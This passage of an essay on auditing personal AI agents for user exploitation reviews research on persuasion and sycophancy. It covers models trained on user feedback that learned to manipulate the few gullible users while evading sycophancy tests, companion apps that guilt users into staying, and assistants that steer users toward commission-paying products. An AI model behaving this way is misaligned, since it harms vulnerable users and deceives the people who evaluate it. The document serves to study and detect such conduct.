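Earlier results were mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT tailored to a reader's psychological profile were more influential than generic ones, based on seven small studies with 1,788 people. In the best-known experiment, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated a social or political question with either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Participants who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than those who debated a person without it.

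That figure combines the difference between software and people with the difference between informed and uninformed opponents. Isolating personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the information. The original paper reported that this difference was significant, but its calculation contained an error. *Author Correction* (2026) puts the increase in odds at 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the experiment was too small to distinguish a large benefit from none.

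In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Telling the model to give facts and evidence did much more, raising the model's effect on opinions from 8.34 points to 10.60.

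The personal facts probably mattered less there because they had little to do with the question, as Rahman and colleagues themselves suggest. A person's age and political party don't change the evidence about a policy very much, but their income and household affect how much risk they should take with their savings, so an argument that mentions these facts may give them a real reason.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested the effect of irrelevant personal details on persuasion. The 407 participants learned about an invented city that was planning a flood barrier, and an assistant then argued against the budget that experts had recommended. The personalised assistant explained its points with analogies from each participant's work, studies or hobbies. An analogy with glazing, for example, would relate to a potter's work without telling her anything more about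 floods. The personalised assistant was less persuasive than a plain, neutral one, and adding a warm tone made it no more persuasive than the plain one. In all four groups, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

Personalisation can also backfire when it is wrong. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people charity appeals written for their own demographic group, a different group or no particular group. Mismatched appeals did worse in one experiment (658 people), and matched appeals did better in the other (642 people). The stakes were tiny, since participants were giving away a ten-cent bonus. An agent that has read a year of Ruth's email would make fewer such mistakes than a writer who knows only four facts about her.

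A small average effect is not very reassuring. If personalisation moved 2% of people by 20 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would be 0.4 points, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Nothing in their results suggests that this happened. But if a provider's agent could find the few people who are susceptible, the provider could profit from exploiting them without affecting the typical user.

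### Learning whom to target

Training can teach a model to exploit users without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models to win approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy conversations and travel bookings. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Common tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. Using another model to filter the training data helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

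Those users were simulated, and the experiment's designers had decided which ones were gullible. A later case showed that user approval can also distort the training of a product with real users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update changed the model's behaviour generally, so it is not evidence that the model targeted particular people.

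Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion training in conversations with human participants. They built a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind, generated at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of the open-source models, over five times what personalisation added, and about 0.63 points to that of commercial models. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

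What the provider trained the agent to increase therefore matters to an auditor at least as much as what the agent knows about its user. The two can also combine. If Ruth's agent can read her bank letters and its training rewards accepted offers, it may learn by itself that people with overdrafts accept more offers at certain times of the month.

### Sycophancy and companions that won't say goodbye

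Sycophancy may be the most common way for an agent to win approval while harming its user. Cheng and colleagues found that models gave more sycophantic personal advice than people did. In their later experiments, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, sycophantic advice left people more convinced that they were right and with less constructive intentions. People still trusted and preferred this advice, so a provider that chose between models by user vote would have kept the more harmful one.

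People also misjudge what persuades them. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic with an assistant that either shared their opinion or opposed it. Participants found the assistants that agreed with them more trustworthy, competent and persuasive, yet the assistants that disagreed changed their opinions more. Agreement can still harm someone by confirming a mistake, which a test that measures only changes of opinion would miss.

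A test of one conversation cannot measure the effects of a chatbot agreeing with someone for months. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire about the user, and a third had no personal information. People felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more useful, to the same extent in all three groups. Personalisation also did not make them more likely to accept impossible suggestions.

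Disclosure of personal details rose faster among people whose chatbot had a memory, although they did not report confiding more. After five days, people with that version or the unpersonalised one had become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot used the questionnaire showed no such decline with friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot repeating survey answers feels more like a machine, and so is less likely to take a friend's place.

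During a pilot, the researchers noticed that the model sometimes intensified the emotions in a conversation, so they rewrote its instructions to prevent this. Their mostly reassuring results therefore apply to a chatbot they had already corrected. A product trained to keep people talking might do worse.

Longer studies give more reason for concern, but the causes of their results are harder to establish. Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. Akbulut and colleagues report that Ibrahim and colleagues studied sycophancy over repeated conversations and found that it can reduce people's satisfaction with their human relationships. In another long trial they describe, by Kirk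 and colleagues, chatbots that behaved as if they wanted a relationship had some effect on users' attachment. Giving the chatbots access to past conversations had no measurable effect on social or emotional health, though it led people to see the chatbot more as a friend than as a tool.

The evidence on companion apps is more direct because the behaviour is easy to observe. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examines 1,200 farewells from users of six popular apps. In roughly 40% of cases, the companion replied with a tactic that discouraged leaving, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or describing itself physically holding them back. In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment,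 and some tactics made them more likely to say they would quit the app. One of the six apps, designed for wellbeing, used no such tactics, so companion apps can evidently work without them.

### An audit procedure

Most of these experiments measure whether an AI system influences people. To tell whether it exploits them, an auditor must also establish who gains and who loses. The following procedure does this for a personal agent, using test accounts whose owners' needs the auditor specifies in advance.

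1. *Run the same request with different profiles.* Ask for a kettle as a user who is rested, then as one who has worked late, keeping everything else the same. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) offers a model for this, with 3,298 test prompts and 13 combinations of profile and earlier conversation. Some runs have no profile, some have one that fits and some have one that doesn't, and the profile varies separately from the conversation. The auditor can then tell whether a change in the answer comes from the agent's stored facts or from what the user has just been discussing.
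2. *Vary the provider's commission while the options stay fixed.* Set it to zero, then to 10% on one kettle, then to 10% on the other. The products, prices and user must not change. Test the whole service and not just the model, because separate software may decide which kettles the model sees.
3. *Score the user's outcome.* Since the auditor wrote the user's needs, she knows which kettle is best and can calculate how much worse the agent's choice is.
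4. *Compare vulnerable users with others.* Calculate what the commission costs each group.
5. *Follow whole conversations, over weeks where possible.* Record what the agent suggests, when it does so and what it does after a refusal.

A difference between profiles is not suspicious by itself. An agent should show cheaper kettles to someone who is overdrawn. Varying the commission helps to separate such good reasons from bad ones:

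extra cost to vulnerable users = (outcome without commission − outcome with commission) for vulnerable users − the same difference for other users

Suppose the commission makes the average purchase $3 worse for rested users and $11 worse for tired ones. The commission then costs tired users $8 more per purchase than rested users. If tiredness worsened choices by the same amount with or without the commission, this difference would be zero.

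The auditor should repeat every run and deliberately create profiles of vulnerable users. If only 2% of users are open to manipulation, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 of them, and an agent that treats the other 980 well will look excellent even if it exploits those 20.

### Why a conversion test is not enough

Companies usually test a new version of a service by giving it to a random half of their users and comparing how many in each half buy something. In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) imagines a compliance officer at a travel company that introduced an AI assistant six months ago. Conversion, the share of users who book, is up 3.1% on the previous quarter. Her board asks whether the assistant steers travellers towards hotels that pay higher commissions. She cannot tell them, because bookings rise both when an assistant finds people better hotels and when it gets better at talking them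 into worse ones.

TourMart, Liu's auditing tool, keeps the traveller and the trip the same and changes only the message. One message comes from a model that has instructions to maximise commission. The other is a plain template that gives the price, the commission rate and any extras. Another model plays the traveller, reads each message and rates how well the trip seems to fit, how far it trusts the message, and how risky and urgent the purchase feels. A fixed rule then decides whether the traveller accepts:

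value of the trip − price + effect of the message ≥ τ × budget

Here τ is the share of her budget that the traveller must gain before she bothers to book. The effect of the message is:

λ × budget × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency)

The setting λ controls how strongly messages count, and κ caps their effect as a share of the budget. In the main test, λ is 1 and κ is 5%.

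Suppose a traveller has a budget of $2,000 and wants to gain at least $100. A trip worth $1,570 to her costs $1,500. Based on the facts alone, she would gain $70, so she declines. If the sales message raises her rating of the fit from 0 to 0.6 and changes nothing else, her perceived gain rises by $36 to $106. She then books the trip, although it is no better than before.

In 143 such pairs, with a Qwen model as the traveller, 12 travellers accepted only after the sales message and one only after the template, a difference of 11 in 143, or 7.69 percentage points. With a Llama model, the difference was 3.50 points and not statistically significant, but a larger sample of 270 pairs gave a significant difference of 2.96 points. The effect appeared strongest, at 14.55 points, when the assistant had the best information about the traveller's preferences, but this figure is based on only eight changed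 decisions.

These figures do not estimate how many real travellers a company steers. No people took part, and Liu included only travellers whose decisions were close enough for a message to tip them. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the commission, despite the term "commission steering", because a model instructed to serve the traveller might well write a more appealing message than a bare template too. An auditor could isolate that effect by comparing two messages from the same model and changing only what the company earns.

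TourMart also takes the recommended trip as given, so it cannot detect an assistant that steers people through its choice of which trip to recommend. Ruth's agent steered her in a similar way when it passed over the cheaper kettle. This kind of steering can have a large effect. Liu cites experiments in which 2,012 people chose e-books. They chose sponsored ones 61.2% of the time with an AI shopping interface, compared with 22.4% with ordinary search, and most didn't notice.

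### A worked example

Suppose a provider tests a new version of its travel agent on 1,000 users and keeps the old version for another 1,000. Bookings rise from 20% to 26%. With groups this large, chance would rarely produce such a difference, so by the usual standard the new version is a success. An auditor then estimates what each booking was worth to the user minus what she paid, and finds that the average is $9 lower with the new version.

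The lower average suggests steering but doesn't yet prove it, because the new version may have helped 60 more people make modest but worthwhile bookings, which would lower the average without harming anyone. The auditor has to count every user who was offered the service, giving those who did not book a score of zero. Whether the result shows steering then depends on the starting average.

| Average outcome per booking | Total for 1,000 users, old version | Total for 1,000 users, new version | Change |
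|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from $24 to $15 | 200 × $24 = $4,800 | 260 × $15 = $3,900 | −$900 |
| Falls from $39 to $30 | 200 × $39 = $7,800 | 260 × $30 = $7,800 | $0 |
| Falls from $60 to $51 | 200 × $60 = $12,000 | 260 × $51 = $13,260 | +$1,260 |

If the average started below $39, the new version leaves users worse off as a group. In the top row, a provider earning $12 a booking would make an extra $720 while its users lost $900. A conversion test would give the same result for all three rows.

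The bottom row could still conceal exploitation. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 users in each group are in financial trouble. With the old version, 20 of them book and gain $60 each, or $1,200 in total. With the new version, 50 book and lose $10 each, or $500 in total. The new version therefore leaves these users $1,700 worse off, while the other 900 are $2,960 better off. The auditor would miss this if she looked only at the overall gain of $1,260. To find out whether the provider's interests are responsible, she would repeat the test with the commission set to zero.

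A booking's value to the user is the hardest number to obtain. For a test account, the auditor can set it in advance. For real users, she can estimate it from refunds, cancellation fees and the price of an equivalent room elsewhere, and by asking them a week later whether they would book the room again. None of these measures is exact, and dollar outcomes vary more than whether someone booked, so measuring them may need a larger test.

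### When every reply looks harmless

An auditor who scores purchases or replies one at a time can miss harm that comes from their sequence. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress and offers a plausible interpretation. Over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps supplying them, so other views become harder for the user to consider. The paper argues for studying such patterns instead of assuming that long use is harmful.

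Li and colleagues give three reasons why this kind of harm is hard to detect. A gradual loss of confidence leaves no single message a reviewer can point to. Users bring their own beliefs and troubles, so an assistant may be causing someone's isolation, responding to it, or both. Researchers also have to decide what to measure, for how long, and what to compare it with.

By sorting an agent's messages, an auditor can easily find some patterns that she would miss by reading them one at a time. Suppose the agent sent Ruth 60 offers over three months, each of them truthful and polite. When the auditor sorts them, she sees that 40 came from partners after ten at night, although partners made only half of the offers available and most of those arrived during the day.

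An auditor can test for exploitative patterns before release with scripted users who return over several simulated weeks. One user might decline the same suggestion four times, say goodnight early, or mention halfway through that she has lost her job. The auditor then checks whether, for example, the agent repeats suggestions more often after she mentions the job loss, or each week keeps her talking longer after she says goodnight.

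### Changes that audits can miss

Testing whether an agent changes what people want requires real users, because a scripted user's wishes are fixed in the script. But if Ruth's agent has talked her out of saving for the roof, her own rating of the year's purchases is no longer reliable. An auditor could score those purchases twice, once against the aims she wrote down in January and once against her current aims. A large gap between the scores would not show whether her earlier or current aims were better, but it would help the auditor choose which conversations to read.

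A comparison group is essential but hard to choose. Without one, Akbulut and colleagues might have concluded that personalisation made people feel closer to the chatbot, when closeness rose equally in every group. But all their groups used a chatbot, so the study could not measure dependence on chatbots in general. That would require people who went without one, and they are becoming harder to find. Studies also lose participants over time, and those who leave may be the ones who felt harmed.

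Short experiments can overstate some effects and understate others. In a follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the change in political opinion remained after a month, so a test on the day overstates the lasting effect of one conversation. Dependence may grow so slowly that a five-day experiment would detect almost none of it.

Dependence on an agent can also grow while every purchase goes well. Ruth's agent might find her the best kettle, hotel and insurance policy for three years. Her purchases would pass every check on outcomes, even as she forgot how to compare policies herself. If the provider then raised its price or started taking commissions, she would find it much harder to leave. One way to measure this dependence is to pause the agent for a week and see what she can still do without it. She would have to agree to the pause, and the people who depend most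 on their agents are the least likely to volunteer. Someone would also have to make sure that her gas bill was paid that week.
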